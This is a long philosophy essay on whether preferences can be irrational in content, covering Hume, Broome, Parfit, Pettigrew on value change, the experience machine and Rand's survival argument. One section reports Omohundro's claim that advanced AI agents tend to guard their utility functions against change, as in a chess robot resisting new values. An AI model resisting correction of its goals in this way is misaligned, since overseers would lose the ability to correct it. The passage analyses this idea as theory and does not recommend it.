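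## Whether the content of a preference can be irrational

The axioms rule out some combinations of preferences but no single preference. A survivalist or a hedonist who calls the biologist irrational therefore has to find fault with what she wants. The Scottish philosopher David Hume thought this was impossible. He wrote in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), that someone could prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger without going against reason.

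### What Hume claimed

Hume thought that reason discovers what is true, either by proof, as in mathematics, or by learning from experience what causes what. A merchant adds up his accounts to find out what will pay a debt, but the total would not move him if he didn't care about the debt. Hume argued that a passion, his word for a desire or emotion, cannot be contrary to reason, because it doesn't represent how things are, as a belief does, and so cannot be false. Being angry, he says, represents nothing, just like being thirsty or more than five feet tall.

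Hume allows people to call a desire unreasonable when it rests on a belief in something that doesn't exist, or when it leads someone to choose means that won't work. A man who longs for a fruit because he thinks it delicious stops longing for it once he learns that it isn't. Even then, Hume adds, the fault strictly lies in the man's judgement, not his desire. The biologist would be making this kind of mistake if she refused the machine because she wrongly thought it would hurt, but she knows exactly what it does.

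Hume claims that where no false belief is involved, the understanding "can neither justify nor condemn" a desire. He did not mean that it would be good or sensible to let the world end. His claim gives no grounds for calling the biologist irrational, but it doesn't support her choice either. The same applies to someone who wants only pleasure.

Hume also explains why people think reason favours certain aims. Some desires are so calm that we hardly feel them, and we mistake them for reason. His examples include kindness to children and the love of life. A survivalist may think reason requires her to stay alive, but if Hume is right, she is feeling a calm desire that most people share.

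### Broome's argument

Most of Hume's followers are moderates, who think that no preference is irrational on its own but that preferences can be irrational in combination. They hold that rationality requires people to prefer effective means to their ends and to keep their preferences consistent. Extreme Humeans think that rationality permits any preferences. John Broome argued in *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) that the moderate position is unstable.

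Broome's example is Maurice, who may be offered any two of three holidays.

- Between home and Rome he chooses home, because cities bore him.
- Between Rome and mountaineering he chooses Rome, because mountaineering frightens him.
- Between mountaineering and home he chooses mountaineering, because staying at home would be cowardly.

His preferences run in a circle, but he has an answer. Staying at home after turning down Rome is one outcome, and staying at home after turning down the mountains is another, because only the second makes him a coward. His ranking is then

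home (Rome refused) ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home (mountaineering refused),

which has no circle in it.

This correction seems fair, but anyone can make one like it. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, imagines an investor called Herb, who says he wants only a high return. He prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the thought of buying certain shares when certain others are on offer. Herb can also remove his circle, by treating "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" as different outcomes. If the description of every option includes the alternative to it, each outcome appears in only one choice between two options, so such choices can never form a circle. The biologist could defend her circular preferences among three jobs in the same way.

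Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, sets out Broome's argument in steps, which run roughly as follows.

1. Rational preferences do not run in a circle.
2. Maurice seems rational, yet his preferences run in a circle.
3. A finer description of the outcomes removes the circle.
4. If people may use any finer description they like, they can remove every circle, and the ban on circles forbids nothing.
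5. To give the ban some force, rationality must either rule out some of these distinctions or require people to be indifferent between outcomes that differ only in ways that don't matter.
6. A moderate Humean cannot accept either rule, because each implies that some preferences are irrational whatever else the person prefers.
7. She must therefore become an extreme Humean or stop being a Humean.

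Broome accepts a rule like the one in step 5. He thinks a difference can justify a preference only if it makes one outcome better than the other. If it really is cowardly to stay at home rather than go mountaineering, Maurice may treat his two ways of staying at home differently.

James Dreier tried to rescue the moderate Humean by asking Maurice whether he would prefer staying at home, without the cowardice, to mountaineering. Maurice can imagine that choice but never face it, because choosing home over mountaineering is what makes him a coward. His new ranking puts home (Rome refused) above Rome, and Rome above mountaineering, so transitivity requires him to answer yes, and he is still inconsistent if he answers no. Filipović objects that Herb could also pass this test, just by having suitable preferences about imaginary choices.

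Mamou rejects step 6, arguing that decision theorists start from a description that already includes everything the agent cares about. For example, a textbook describes the outcomes of a bet on a ball's colour only as sums of money, on the assumption that the bettor doesn't care about the colour for its own sake. Maurice can't claim that both of his descriptions are complete. He is irrational if the one with three outcomes is complete, but not if the one with four is. We have to decide which is complete before we apply decision theory, so a moderate Humean can apply the axioms without accepting either of Broome's rules. Mamou concedes that an argument against Hume might still succeed at that earlier stage. Filipović replies that if the agent's own concerns settle the description, Herb is entitled to his four outcomes, and if something else settles it, we need a standard beyond consistency.

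Mamou's reply is stronger than this suggests, because whether someone cares about a difference is a fact about her. The biologist's preferences are circular because she chose whichever job was better on two of three criteria. She doesn't care which job she turned down, so the finer description would misrepresent her, and her preferences still violate the axioms. Dreier similarly says that Maurice would be irrational if he had simply failed to notice that his preferences were circular. Coherence therefore constrains people who care about the options themselves, but not Herb, if he sincerely cares about the pairings. Anyone who still finds him irrational has to say that the pairings aren't worth caring about.

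Suppose Broome is right that rationality requires a rule about which differences between outcomes may matter. The need for a rule is no evidence for the hedonist's rule in particular, because other rules would also let the ban on circular preferences exclude something. A hedonist could propose that only differences in how outcomes feel may matter. The biologist would then have to be indifferent between discovering how limbs regrow and merely seeming to discover it, if the two felt exactly alike. A survivalist could instead propose that only the length of a life may matter, and someone else could include truth and friendship.

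### Agony on a Tuesday

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) argued that some desires are irrational in themselves. He thought Hume was wrong to treat reasoning as concerned only with beliefs, because there are also reasons for acting. In his view, a desire can be irrational because it provides no reason to act. Parfit uses "irrational" to mean open to rational criticism, which comes in degrees, so calling a desire irrational can be a milder criticism than it sounds.

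Parfit's best-known example is a man who cares about his pleasures and pains on every future day except Tuesdays. He would choose a very painful operation next Tuesday over a much less painful one next Wednesday. He knows how much it will hurt, that he will be the one who suffers, and that "Tuesday" is only a name on a calendar. When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone would. But when he plans ahead, his preferences can satisfy all the axioms, because he can count pain on a future Tuesday as zero. If he is irrational then, it is because of what he prefers. Parfit thinks he is, because the fact that agony will come on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it.

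Parfit says the same of a man who gives generously to flood victims within a mile of his home and nothing to those a quarter of a mile further away. Each man draws an arbitrary line. But Parfit finds nothing irrational in loving cold showers, or in hating the squeak of chalk while tolerating very similar sounds. He even defends the wish for parsley on the moon, a whim that the philosopher Thomas Nagel described.

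Sharon Street defended indifference to future Tuesdays in a 2009 paper about "ideally coherent eccentrics", people whose values are bizarre but fit together perfectly. She thinks that what a person has reason to do depends on that person's own values, and she has also argued that evolution undermines the belief in values independent of us. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (Chappell 2009) describes two ways Street reads the case. On one reading, the man's preferences change at midnight. His earlier self arranges for his Tuesday self to suffer, and his Tuesday self tries to undo the arrangement, almost as if they were different people.

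On the other reading, the man stays indifferent even during the pain. Street calls him Indy and supposes that an odd evolutionary history has given him a regular psychological cycle that lets him feel pain on Tuesdays with the detachment of a Buddhist monk on hot coals. It no longer seems irrational for him to book his operation for a Tuesday.

Chappell objects that Indy may not care about Tuesdays at all. If he were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could notice that pain had stopped bothering him and work out that it must be Tuesday. He prefers pain that doesn't make him suffer. Like Maurice, he seems irrational only until we describe the outcomes more fully.

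Chappell therefore changes the choice to one between moderate suffering on Wednesday and intense suffering on Tuesday, when Indy will be tricked into thinking it is Wednesday so that he doesn't detach himself from the suffering. If he chooses Wednesday, he isn't really indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses Tuesday, he can no longer say that he is avoiding suffering, which is what made him seem reasonable.

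This is a good answer to the example of Indy, but it doesn't prove that someone who chose Tuesday would be irrational. Chappell relies on intuition for that. Adams (1989) notes that Parfit does too, since he gives no argument for treating pain as rationally important when he wouldn't treat the smell of eucalyptus that way. Street's supporters could say that a man who chose intense suffering on a Tuesday would be deeply strange but not mistaken. Many people will find that hard to accept. Their intuition supports the claim that agony is no less bad on a Tuesday, but it leaves open what else may matter besides pain.

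### Where reasons come from

Parfit was a realist about reasons, meaning he thought there are truths about what we have reason to want. In *An Interview with Derek Parfit* (1995), he said that most good reasons for acting come from our reasons for having desires, not from the desires themselves. In one of his earlier examples, my reason for reading a book may be that it is witty, not simply that I want to read it. On this view, the man has a reason to avoid the Tuesday operation because it will hurt more, whether or not he cares now.

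Bernard Williams held that a person's reasons depend on her motives, including those she could reach by thinking clearly from the ones she already has. Philosophers call such reasons internal. An external reason would apply to her whatever her motives were. Williams's main argument, as Kogelmann describes it, is that a reason must be able to explain why someone acts, and an external reason can't. Suppose someone tells the biologist that the vault would lengthen her life, but no amount of clear thinking could lead her from what she cares about to entering it. The prospect of a longer life could then never explain her entering, so Williams would conclude that it gives her no reason to enter.

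But people sometimes fail to act on what they judge to be their strongest reasons. *What's Special about Humeanism* concludes that Humeans can say at most that a person will be motivated by her reasons insofar as she is rational. A realist can accept that too, because she thinks a fully rational person would respond to what is good. In the 1995 interview, Parfit borrows Christine Korsgaard's example of someone too depressed to care about anything, who can still believe that she has a reason to act because she will regret it if she doesn't. He adds that a belief about reasons might move people through a general desire to do what they have reason to do. So Williams's argument, like the egoist's about motivation, depends on the disputed question of what a fully rational person could want.

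Both positions face a difficulty. Williams has to say that someone has no reason to avoid agony next year if she has no motive to avoid it and couldn't reach one by thinking clearly. The realist has to explain how we know which facts give us reasons, and the Tuesday case suggests that she will eventually appeal to intuition. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, adds that even if realism is true, knowing what we ought to do doesn't settle what to do. The biologist might agree that she ought to enter the vault and still ask whether to enter it, although many philosophers would call her incoherent if she then decided not to.

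### The premise that the restrictive claims need

Even if the realist is right that the man who ignores future Tuesdays is irrational, a survivalist needs a much stronger premise to show that the biologist is irrational too.

| Premise | What follows for the biologist |
|---|---|
| Some preferences are irrational because of their content | Nothing, until someone shows that hers are among them |
| Everyone must care about staying alive | Nothing, because she does care about it |
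| Nobody may care as much about anything else | She may value research, but she must choose the vault |
| Nobody may value anything else for its own sake | She may want research only as a means of staying alive |

We can replace survival in the argument with pleasure or reproduction. With reproduction, even the second premise is hard to believe, because it implies that everyone who is happy not to have children is irrational.

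Parfit discusses a premise like the third, offered in support of the theory that each person should always do what is best for himself. On this premise, everyone must care about his own interests, and it is irrational to care as much about anything else. Parfit objects with an imagined case in which he chooses a painful death to save several other people. He knows all the facts, and if he let them die, he would feel no remorse and the rest of his life would be well worth living. He thinks his desire to save them is no less rational than concern for himself. He says the same of artists who want above all to produce a masterpiece and of scientists who, much like the biologist, want above all to make a fundamental discovery.

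A survivalist might answthat it is rational for the biologist to love research but irrational for her to put it before survival. Parfit considers a similar reply and finds it weak. If her desire for discovery is no less rational than her desire to live, and discovery is what she most wants when she knows the facts and thinks clearly, it is hard to see why acting on it would be irrational. The survivalist therefore has to argue that the desire itself is less rational.

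Parfit admits that he hasn't proved his view. He suspects that self-interest seems supreme partly because people have taught this for more than two thousand years. Christian writers had little reason to question it, since morality and self-interest never conflict if wrongdoers go to hell. But people have also long taught others to admire self-sacrifice, so the same suspicion applies to the intuition that the heroic death in his example is rational.

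A hedonist might try to avoid the strong premise by claiming that anyone who thought clearly would want only pleasure. Parfit's discussion of ideal deliberation suggests a dilemma for her. If she defines "thinking clearly" to exclude anyone who wants real discoveries, she assumes her conclusion. If she is predicting what people would want after reflection, she needs evidence.

The hedonist might also compare the biologist to Parfit's man with the Tuesdays. He treats equal pains differently because of the day, and the biologist treats equal pleasures differently because of something outside her experience. But he can't point to anything about Tuesdays that makes agony more acceptable, whereas the biologist can say that she finds out how limbs regrow in one life and not in the other. The hedonist may think this isn't worth caring about, but that assumes only experience matters. Parfit's case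 doesn't support that assumption, and the man he condemns in it is himself a hedonist.

By a different substantive standard, a person who wants only pleasure would be irrational. On the objective list theories of well-being that Parfit describes in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, friendship and knowledge can be good for us even if we don't want them. If such a theory is true, and rationality requires us to care about what is good for us, then a man can be irrational even when he loses no pleasure. For example, he might have a choice between a real friend and an actor who would give him exactly the same pleasure, and care so little about the difference that he tosses a coin. He would be overlooking a reason to choose the friend, much as Parfit's man overlooks a reason to avoid agony on a Tuesday. Someone who chose the vault because she cared only about staying alive would be irrational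 by the same standard.

A less strict realist could hold that friendship and knowledge are goods that anyone may pursue for their own sake but nobody has to. On that view, neither the biologist nor the man who tosses the coin is irrational.

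## Offers that change what the agent values

In the offers so far, the biologist's values stayed the same whatever she chose. But an offer can also change what a person wants, and the strongest argument for accepting bliss relies on this. Once she was in the machine, she would be glad she had accepted.

The machine as first described gives this argument little support. She would be delighted with discoveries she wrongly believed she had made, but she would still care whether they were real, and might be horrified to learn the truth. So suppose the machine also alters her values, and within a week she cares only about how her life feels. When she then learns that her laboratory is a simulation and that she chose to enter it, she doesn't mind and, knowing all the facts, thinks she chose well.

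### Present values, later values, or both

She could judge the offer by her current values, by the values she would have later, or by some mixture of the two. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2018) describes struggling with this problem for over a decade while he wondered whether to adopt a child. He disliked that parenthood would leave him less time for his friends, but he had watched some of them become parents and come to value time with their children more than time with him.

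Suppose staying out of the machine is worth 1 to the biologist now and 1 to her later, since her values won't change if she stays out. Entering it is worth 0.4 to her now, as before, and 2 to the person she would become.

| Rule | Staying | Machine | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present values only | 1 | 0.4 | Refuse |
| Later values only | 1 | 2 | Accept |
| Both, with equal weight | 1 | 1.2 | Accept |
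| Both, with three-quarters of the weight on the present | 1 | 0.8 | Refuse |

Judging a choice only by one's later values makes it too easy to abandon one's current values. Pettigrew compares reducing the oppression in the world with changing oneself to make peace with it. If all that matters is how satisfied a person ends up, making peace may well be the better choice, because it is often easier.

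Judging only by present values also has odd results. In another of Pettigrew's examples, Erik can pay £50 now for a trip to a theme park when he is ninety. He would love the rides today but probably won't by then. If his present love of rides settles the matter, it seems he should pay. A defender of present values can answer that Erik wants to go on the rides only for as long as he enjoys them, so even now he doesn't want to go on them at ninety if he won't enjoy them then. If the biologist's interest in salamanders is conditional in this way, as many desires are, she loses nothing she cares about when the machine removes it. But she may want to find out how limbs regrow even if she loses interest, and then the change is a loss by her present values.

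Shemmer (2020), in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, describes a harder case, in which a young climber jumps between rocks without a rope and doesn't care about the pain and disability that a fall would bring. David Sobel thinks the climber still has a reason to be careful, on the principle that anyone who will later have a reason to get something already has a reason to help bring it about. Shemmer objects that someone who expected to care only about money in old age would then have to start working towards it now, even if such a life didn't appeal to her. He thinks future reasons sometimes count, partly because people often misjudge what they care about now, so the climber may be wrong to think he doesn't care about getting hurt.

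Even if Sobel is right, the biologist doesn't have to enter. The climber will want to be free of pain whatever he does today, but the biologist will want a life of pure bliss only if she accepts the offer. If she declines, she will later have reasons to continue her research, and by Sobel's principle those reasons also count now.

### Gandhi's pill

A well-known thought experiment supports judging an offer to change one's values by the values one has now. Someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. According to Wikipedia's *Instrumental convergence*, he refuses because one of his final aims is never to kill anyone, and he knows that he would probably kill people if he came to want to.

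The pill would turn Gandhi into a killer who might be delighted with it, but that doesn't count in its favour if he judges by what he wants now. He also doesn't need any special attachment to his own character to refuse it. He protects his values because keeping them helps him achieve what he wants, much as an agent with almost any aim has some reason to stay alive.

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro generalised the point to artificial agents. In *The basic AI drives* (2008), he argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. One of these is to keep the same utility function. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of an agent that loves books until a malicious arsonist persuades it to burn them. By the agent's original standard, the new goal is worse than useless, because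 it makes the agent destroy what it used to love. An agent that can foresee such a change therefore has a reason to prevent it. In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a chess-playing robot resists a change that would make it value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

Omohundro allows exceptions.

- An agent's utility might depend directly on what its stored utility function contains.
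- Storing the function might take up so much space that the agent gains by deleting parts it expects never to use.
- An agent might adopt a costly desire for revenge and show it to others, so that nobody dares to attack.

*Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* adds that a very poor system might accept payment for promoting a marketer's products, and that a defeated military system would rather keep some of its goals than be destroyed. In all these cases the agent's present goals favour the change. Jürgen Schmidhuber similarly concluded that a proof-based self-modifying program can rewrite its utility function only after proving that the rewrite is useful according to the present one.

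The biologist could also have a reason to let her values change. If the machine's owner promised to fund ten salamander laboratories once she was inside, she might agree to lose her interest in salamanders, because she wants somebody to solve the problem.

Gandhi's argument shows that an agent who judges by her present values can coherently refuse an offer she would later be glad to have accepted. The argument assumes that the agent judges this way, so it doesn't show that everyone must. Unlike the agents Omohundro has in mind, people can have goals that are inconsistent or unknown to them. Wikipedia notes that they also sometimes seem happy to let their final values drift.

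### Glad either way

The biologist will be glad of her choice whether she refuses the machine, and so keeps her values, or accepts it. She therefore can't decide by asking which choice she would later be glad she made. The philosophers Hare and Hedden call such choices self-reinforcing.

According to Pettigrew, the argument from hindsight shows that the agent must enter only if she knows that she would be glad if she entered and that she would not be glad if she stayed. The second premise is false. Pettigrew thinks that being glad she entered wouldn't even show that entering is permissible. His example is Deborah, who has a virus that would give any child she conceived now a very high chance of an aggressive cancer at about forty. If she waits three months, her child will face no such risk. If she doesn't wait, she will probably love the child so much that she wouldn't swap that child for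 any other. She would then be glad she hadn't waited, but this is a poor reason not to wait.

Regret is no better a guide. Another of his characters, Cheragh, has a novel in mind that meets her present literary standards. Writing it would raise her standards, and she would then wish she hadn't written it. If she didn't write it, her standards would stay the same and she would wish she had.

The reasoning also fails because being glad or sorry after a choice doesn't measure how much the agent will value what it gets, which is what counts. Pettigrew imagines two set menus at a laboratory that studies taste. One starts with a pill that makes him love lemon sorbet, and love chocolate ice cream even more, and ends with the sorbet. The other starts with a pill that makes him hate both, though chocolate slightly less, and ends with the chocolate. If he gets the sorbet, he will wish he had the chocolate,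 and if he gets the chocolate, he will be glad it isn't sorbet. The sorbet menu is still obviously better, because he will love what he eats.

This correction helps the machine's defender, who can drop the claim that the biologist would be glad. The defender can instead say that the biologist would value her life in the machine at 2, twice as much as she would ever value her current life.

But the machine would produce this enthusiasm directly, so her enthusiasm is weak evidence that a life of bliss is better. A machine with different settings could make her just as enthusiastic about the vault, or about sorting buttons. Pettigrew discusses a similar worry that L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein raised about nudges, which steer people's choices without forcing them. One test of a nudge is whether people approve of it afterwards. If the nudge leads to a choice that changes their values, they may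 approve only because of that change.

### Weighing the two selves

Pettigrew compares a person to a university, which lasts for a long time while its members change. The self who makes a decision is like the university's chief executive, who acts for past and future members as well as present ones. She should use her present beliefs about what will happen, since they already reflect her evidence, but score each outcome by a weighted average of how much her selves at different times value it.

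With only the present self and one later self, let w be the present self's weight and 1 − w the later self's. Staying scores 1 whatever the weights are. The machine scores

0.4w + 2(1 − w) = 2 − 1.6w,

which is more than 1 only if w is less than 0.625. So she should enter if her present self has less than 62.5% of the weight, and refuse if it has more. Pettigrew works through a case with the same structure, in which Aneri is choosing between conservation work and the police. Conservation is worth 5 to her now and later. Police work is worth 3 to her now, but it would change her values and be worth 10 to her afterwards. She should join the police only if her present self has less than five-sevenths of the weight.

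The answer therefore depends on the weights. Pettigrew suggests that a later self should usually count for less the further its values are from the present self's. He draws on Parfit's example of a young Russian socialist who will inherit large estates. The young man signs a document that gives the land to the peasants and that only his wife can cancel, and he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks her to. Years later, he has lost his ideals and asks her to cancel it. Parfit thinks she should keep her promise, and that the older man can't release her from it because she made it to someone so different. Once in the machine, the biologist would care about hardly anything she cares about now, so on this view her later self should count for little.

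However, forty years in the machine contain many more moments than the one in which she decides. If each year counted equally, and she had cared about research for twenty years before spending forty in the machine, the selves who care about research would have a third of the weight, and the machine would score about 1.47. Pettigrew permits unequal weights, and he thinks past selves can deserve weight when the present self has benefited from their sacrifices, as may be true of a scientist who spent her twenties training.

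It is also a problem if the later self gets very large utility from the machine. If the machine were worth 20 to her later self, she would refuse only if that self had less than about 3% of the weight. If it were worth 200, the limit would be about 0.3%. Pettigrew replies to a similar worry that a self with more extreme values is also more distant from the present self, and so has less weight. But this protects her only if the weight falls about as fast as the utility rises, and weighting selves by how close their values are doesn't by itself guarantee that.

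### What the comparison assumes

Utilities have no natural zero or unit, which is harmless when we consider a person's preferences at a single time. But the weighing rule adds the utilities of selves with different values, so those selves need a common zero as well as a common unit. For example, someone could subtract 1.5 from every utility of the later self and represent that self's preferences equally well. The machine would then be worth 0.5 to her later self, and staying would score higher whatever the weights were.

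A simple way to get both is to give every self's worst outcome a utility of 0 and its best outcome a utility of 1. If ordinary life is best for the biologist now and bliss is best for her later self, each gets 1, and the machine can't be the better choice as long as her present self has any weight. But Pettigrew shows that this method gives the wrong results. A man who kept imagining worse tortures would raise the utility of everything else, including a lemon ice cream, just by extending the bottom of his scale.

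The economist John Harsanyi proposed comparing people's utilities by empathy. The biologist would imagine being her present self in her laboratory and being her later self in the machine, and ask which she preferred. Pettigrew doubts that people can do this for the changes that matter most, and prefers to rely on the later self's judgement of how much her values have changed. After entering, she might judge that the value she places on bliss has risen by 1.6 times the difference in value she used to see between death and ordinary life. Since bliss started at 0.4 and that difference was 1, bliss would now be worth 2. This gives the number a meaning, but she needs it before she enters, when she can only guess what her later self would report.

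L. A. Paul argues that such guesses often fail. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she discusses experiences that teach people something they could not have learned otherwise, and experiences that change what they value. Having a child may do both. Before such an experience, in her view, people can't know what it will be like for them or empathise well enough with the person they will become. Even though the biologist knows exactly how the machine works, she doesn't know what decades of bliss are like for someone who wants nothing else.

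She could treat this as ordinary uncertainty. If she thinks the machine is equally likely to be worth 0.5 or 3.5 to her later self, the average is 2 and the calculation is unchanged. She might base those probabilities on the reports of people already inside. Paul would object that someone who makes a life-changing choice from other people's reports isn't choosing authentically, since she doesn't grasp for herself what she is choosing. That is a serious drawback for anyone who wants to shape her own life, but people who choose a medical treatment because of other patients' experiences don't seem irrational. Paul's argument is stronger against someone who insists that the machine must be worth 2, or 200, to her later self, because she has had no chance to learn its value.

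### A desire for the machine

Many philosophers who reject hedonism because of the experience machine accept a desire theory of well-being instead. A desire theorist can easily explain what is wrong with the original machine, since the biologist wants real discoveries and wouldn't get them.

The explanation no longer works once the machine changes her desires. Inside, she would want only bliss and would have all of it, whereas outside she wants many things she may never get. If well-being consists only in having satisfied desires, a desire theorist may have to advise her to acquire a desire for the machine and then enter it. Parfit gives a similar example without pleasure. Someone offers to addict you to a drug that has no pleasant effects. You will wake each morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose, and you will always have one available. A theory that adds up satisfied desires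 implies that the addiction could greatly improve your life, which few people would believe.

Desire theorists can reply that only desires about one's life as a whole count, as Parfit suggested, and most people have no such desire to be an addict. But the machine could alter those desires too. Alternatively, they can deny that creating a desire in someone and then satisfying it benefits that person. That removes the case for the pill, but makes it harder to explain how people benefit from new interests they had no wish to acquire.

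Nozick never meant the experience machine to support desire theories. Ben Bramble points out in *The Experience Machine* (2016) that Nozick, writing in 1989, called connection with reality important "whether or not we desire it". Bramble adds that if someone has no desire for reality and would gladly plug in, we tend to think she is making a mistake and would miss something. He concludes that the machine may threaten both hedonism and desire theories.

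A desire theorist could reply that we are judging this person by our own desire for reality. Bramble doubts that he has this desire, yet he still finds it highly intuitive that plugging in would not be best. His report is some evidence against the reply, though it comes from one philosopher, and people can be wrong about what they want. Even if he is right, the person who plugs in would be missing something good, but it doesn't follow that she is irrational.

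### Education and moral growth

Guarding one's present values seems to rule out good changes as well as bad ones. A young man who grew up believing that slavery is just might be offered a place at a college where he knows most students come to oppose it. He could reason as Gandhi does. If he goes, he will probably end up working against slavery, so by his present values he should stay at home.

Whether he should depends on his present values. If he wants society to be just, and supports slavery because he thinks it just, he has a reason to find out whether he is wrong. If he is, changing his view would serve an aim he already has. People can also want to change without thinking they are mistaken. Pettigrew's character Giang has no time for frivolity but would like to value it a little more, so he has a reason to spend time with a friend who strikes a better balance. Most people have aims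 of this kind, so judging by present values doesn't usually stop them from learning.

It does stop some people. If the young man wants slavery to continue whatever the arguments against it, his present values count against going to college, and he may be coherent in refusing. A realist about reasons can say he is ignoring a reason to change. Others can say he is coherent but his values are terrible. Weighing both his present and later selves doesn't solve the problem either. It gives his later self some say, but if a later self counts for less the further its values are from his present ones, the opponent of slavery he might become counts for as little as an equally distant self whom the college had corrupted.

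Being open to growth gives the biologist a reason to listen to arguments that only pleasure matters, and perhaps to try pleasures she has dismissed. She has much less reason to enter a machine that would convince her even if the arguments were bad. But the difference between learning and merely being changed isn't always clear. A new parent's love for a child doesn't come from weighing arguments, and it would probably have been as strong for a different child. Yet few parents regard it as something merely done to them, and many would say it showed them something worth caring about.

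## Arguments that survival or reproduction must come first

Staying alive, like keeping one's values, helps with almost any aim. Some writers go further and conclude that survival or reproduction must be the final aim. They start from two facts: dead people want nothing, and kinds of creature that fail to reproduce disappear.

### Rand's argument from life to value

The novelist Ayn Rand, who called her philosophy Objectivism, made the best-known argument for putting life first. She sets it out in "The Objectivist Ethics" (Rand, 1964), which began as a lecture in 1961.

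1. A value is something one acts to gain or keep. There must therefore be someone for whom it is a value, and that someone must face an alternative.
2. The fundamental alternative is between existing and not existing, and only living things face it. Matter merely changes its form, whereas an organism dies if it stops doing what keeps it alive.
3. So only living things can have values.
4. People want some things as means to others. The chain must end in something wanted for its own sake, or nothing in it would be worth wanting.
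5. Only life is an end in itself.
6. So each organism's own life is its ultimate value. Whatever furthers it is good and whatever threatens it is evil.

To support the third step, Rand imagines a robot that moves and acts but cannot be damaged, changed or destroyed. She thinks that nothing could be good or bad for this robot, and that it therefore could not have goals.

Robert Nozick criticised Rand's argument in "On the Randian Argument" (1971). He asked whether someone could program a machine to value states of affairs that don't affect it. For example, Rand's robot might guard a pond of salamanders. If the pond dried up, the robot would have failed, even though nothing had happened to the robot. Forrester (2015), in *Criticism of Nozick on Objectivism*, defends Rand's conclusion but gives up her example, because an indestructible robot would break the laws of physics. He relies instead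 on the difference between living things, which can have problems, and things like rocks, which can't, though a machine that guards a pond isn't much like a rock.

A better defence of Rand is that a goal differs from a mere effect because it benefits the agent. A robot that gathers stones into piles also leaves footprints, and if neither result benefits it, there seems to be no reason to call the piles its goal. Similarly, a heart pumps blood and thumps, and we call pumping its function partly because pumping keeps the animal alive. But we can also identify the robot's goal by looking at what it corrects. If someone scatters the stones, it piles them up again, but if someone sweeps away the footprints, it carries on without restoring them. This shows that it is aiming at the piles, whether or not they benefit it. One might still doubt that a robot without a mind really values anything, but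 that doubt doesn't depend on whether the robot can die.

### From a condition to an aim

Nozick objected that even if only living things can have values, it doesn't follow that life is a value. Rand would need a further principle, perhaps that whatever makes values possible is itself valuable. But if nobody ever got cancer, nobody would value a cure, so this principle would make it good that people get cancer. Someone could limit the principle to whatever is necessary for every value. Nozick pointed out that, on Rand's own account, nobody could have any values without being mortal and having something left to achieve. The limited principle would therefore make mortality a value, which is awkward for a view that puts life first.

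Rand's argument passes through four claims that are easy to run together.

| Claim | Does it follow from the claim above it? |
|---|---|
| Nobody can value anything without being alive | (starting point) |
| Anyone who values something has a reason to stay alive | Usually, because the dead can't work for what they valued |
| Life is worth valuing for its own sake | No, because a means can be indispensable and still be only a means |
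| Life is the only thing worth valuing for its own sake | No, because there may be other ends |

The biologist can't value anything without oxygen either, but she doesn't want oxygen for its own sake.

Rand's point about chains of means doesn't show that survival must come first. *Is Life the Ultimate Value* quotes Aristotle making a similar point, that desire would be empty if we chose everything for the sake of something else. At most, this shows that every chain has an end. The biologist's grant application may end in knowing how limbs regrow, and her train journey in seeing a friend. When Huemer sets out Rand's reasoning in numbered steps in *Critique of "The Objectivist Ethics"*, he has to add premises that she leaves unstated. Here she needs the premise that every chain ends in life.

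Her defenders sometimes reply that survival is the only possible ultimate aim. They argue that everything we do makes us slightly more or less likely to survive, and that any other ultimate aim leads to death if we pursue it consistently. But everything we do also uses more or less energy, and that doesn't make saving energy our ultimate aim. A life devoted to research does end in death, but so does every life, and a person who lives that way may still reach eighty.

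Rand also held, in the later essay "Causality Versus Duty", that nobody has a duty to live, but that people who choose to live must do what life requires. This weakens the argument against the biologist, because she has chosen to live but hasn't chosen to put living before everything else. She must eat if she wants to stay alive, but she may want other things too.

### Survival or flourishing

Rand herself would not send the biologist to the vault. Her standard is "man's survival *qua* man", meaning everything a rational being needs to live as one for a whole lifetime. She says this is not merely physical survival, or survival on any terms. In her view, productive work is the central purpose of such a life, and a person living it places nothing above their perception of reality, so she would presumably want the biologist to refuse the machine as well. In Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged*, the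 hero, John Galt, promises to kill himself if his enemies torture the woman he loves in order to control him. Justin Mallone, another defender of Rand whom Forrester quotes, adds, contrary to absolute survivalism, that a soldier may accept a very dangerous mission because he values killing a tyrant more than a better chance of living.

Nozick wondered how Rand gets from staying alive to living as a rational being. Rationality isn't the only thing that sets people apart from other animals, and some people survive their whole lives by living off others. Rand answers that such parasites depend on luck and on people who think. Mallone says reason matters because people need it to stay alive. Both answers treat reason as a means of survival, so neither explains what is wrong with a parasite who lives to ninety.

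The philosophers Douglas Den Uyl and Douglas Rasmussen took a different approach in a 1978 reply to Nozick. *The telos of the Randian humanum* (2008) quotes the main steps. They argue that every living thing is a living thing of some kind, so its ultimate value is life as that kind of thing. Human beings are rational animals, so on their view each person's ultimate value is life as a rational animal, which at least means acting on judgements she reaches by thinking in concepts. In a later exchange on Cato Unbound (2010), Rasmussen called the survivalist reading of Rand "most implausible".

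According to *The telos of the Randian humanum*, the word "life" changes its meaning during the argument. It first means continued existence, because that is what every organism can lose, but by the end it means a flourishing life. The premise that every living thing belongs to some kind doesn't justify this change. Every human being is also in some particular place, but it doesn't follow that a person's location determines what it is for her life to go well.

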